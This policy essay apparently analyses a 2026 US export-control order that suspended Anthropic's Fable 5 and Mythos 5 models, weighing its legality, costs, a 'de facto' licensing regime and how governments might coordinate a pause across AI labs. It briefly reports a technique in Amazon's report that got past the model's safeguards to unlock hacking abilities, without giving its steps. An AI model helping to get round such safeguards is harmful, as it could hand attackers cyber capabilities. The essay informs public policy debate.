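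On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

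Officials and people close to Anthropic disagree about what led to the letter. The accounts below come from Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Anthropic's statement, and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), which relays David Sacks's views.

| Question | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
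| How serious was the flaw? | It opened up the advanced model's hacking abilities; Sacks spoke of a "cyber weapon" | It revealed a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find |
| What did officials ask for? | A repair or a withdrawal, which the company refused | A withdrawal within 90 minutes, without details |
| How did the company respond? | It brushed off the concerns, and said that Amodei was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, its executives replied within 15 minutes, and it never refused a repair |

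Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but it named the models, so others with the report could check the result.

### Was the order legal?

Commerce used the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. An "is informed" letter under these rules tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

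However, using a model may not count as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can legally be an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights, the numbers that make it work. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology was not enough to count as a release. The department could argue that a foreign lab might copy the model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. But its rules on releases to foreigners inside the country do not cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

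Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although its order covered foreigners from every country. A second basis was a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was plausible on its face, while the *Harvard Law Review* essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Someone sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, before a court was likely to rule on them.

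### What the order achieved and what it cost

Anthropic responded to the order by sending senior engineers to Washington and holding daily online meetings with the government. It trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government computing power for research, earlier access to new models and quicker warnings about broken safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Mythos 5 returned on 26 June for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". Fable 5 followed on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

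Meanwhile, the defenders had lost a tool they used to find flaws before attackers did. A security researcher quoted by the R Street Institute called the order "an own goal". The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. War on the Rocks warned that unpredictable interruptions could push developers and governments toward Chinese models. In Europe, some people saw the order as proof that Washington could switch off its allies' AI. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that the order was a deliberate move against allies and thinks the security concern may have been legitimate.

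The same order would be a poor tool for the ten-day suspension. It restricts access by foreigners, so Lab B could perhaps comply by sending its foreign engineers home and letting its agents keep writing code for the Americans.

### Is this a licensing system?

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. He makes the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He says no single step created the system. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. In July the government reportedly gave OpenAI permission for a broad launch, and in August it finished its voluntary framework for testing models but kept the text secret.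 Conner argues that after June no lab could treat such requests as voluntary.

The administration describes its policy very differently. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump refused to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation". The order also says, in a passage Conner quotes, that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or approval before release. Officials presented the action against Anthropic as a response to one company's recklessness. But Fox Business also heard from several sources that the government had told Anthropic its release would be the first test case for the order, which fits Conner's account better.

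Conner seems right about the practical effect on the largest labs, although the evidence comes from only two companies. In one way "licensing" is too kind a word, because licence applicants usually know the criteria and can appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of licensing because the order came after the release and followed no agreed threshold.

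People disagree less about whether the government should have some power of this kind. Conner concedes that the June action may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, if the process is fair and based on technical facts.

### What an order can't do

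The Commerce Department could switch off Fable 5 but not Kimi K2.7. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of the most capable AI, and that Washington should regulate it at home instead. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that even the developer loses control of a model's weights after publishing them. In the suspension, an American order could stop Labs A to D, but the plan would still fail if Lab E carried on, just as it would if one lab broke a voluntary agreement.

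A single authority would also need to know what to order. In June, Amazon gave the warning and Anthropic made the repair. Rozenshtein noted that barring foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed for that repair. A single authority can still act before it understands everything, and it can demand records that a rival lab could only request. But companies may become less open if they expect punishment. A lab in Lab A's position might wait longer to call the US agency if it thought the agency would shut down its products that evening.

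A central authority can also make a mistake for everyone at once. Suppose the agency and each lab would mistake a false alarm for a real danger 10% of the time. If the agency decides alone, it will stop all the labs unnecessarily in 10% of false alarms. If three of the five labs must agree, and they judge independently, they will do so in fewer than 1%. However, they would all be looking at Lab A's evidence, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. The labs also all have commercial reasons to call a real danger a false alarm, and voting takes time.

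The authority may have other motives. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank. These facts made the order harder to trust, though they don't prove that the security concern was false.

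### Commanding at home and coordinating abroad

Governments can give one commander authority over some decisions and negotiate the rest. Even Hope, who argues strongly for unity of command, wants a single commander only for operations and would leave strategy to NATO's council, where governments can argue and compromise. Hope also counts Foch in 1918 and Schwarzkopf in 1991 as successes for unity of command, although Davis uses Foch as an example of unity of effort. The allies mixed the two approaches in these cases, so both writers can find support in them.

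| Mixed form | What one authority decides | What equals settle together |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and the United States, 1942–45 | Operations in one theatre of war | Strategy and the division of resources |
| Hope's plan for Afghanistan | NATO and American military operations | Strategy, drugs policy and relations with Pakistan |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | Bank rescues in each country | Common standards and monitoring |
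| A possible arrangement for AI | Whether labs in one country must stop | When they stop, how to check, and when to restart |

In the two military examples, a council of governments stands above the commander. The United States and China have no such council for AI, so an arrangement between them would look more like the 2008 response. But governments cooperated then partly because they shared the harm and its cause was clear, which might not be true of Lab A's fault.

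A single authority within each country would still make the stag hunt easier. Five independent labs that are each 80% reliable would have far less trust than they need, because any one of them could break the pause. If Washington could command the four American labs and Beijing could command Lab E, each government would have to trust only the other, and 80% reliability would be enough.

This assumes that governments have the same scores as labs. If continuing alone brought a large enough military advantage, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma instead, and no amount of trust would be enough. A government with command over its labs could also order them to keep going when they wanted to stop. Central control would remove several chances for the plan to fail, but much more would depend on two decisions.

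An American law could limit some of these risks by letting the US agency enforce only a plan that the labs had already written and rehearsed. The plan would draw on the knowledge of the labs' engineers, and companies obeying a legal order would have less to fear from antitrust law. The order could lapse after 72 hours unless Lab E had stopped too. Lab D's investors could no longer make it leave on the eighth day. But the agency would still have to decide whether to believe the Chinese ministry's claim that Lab E's unreleased models were no longer writing code.
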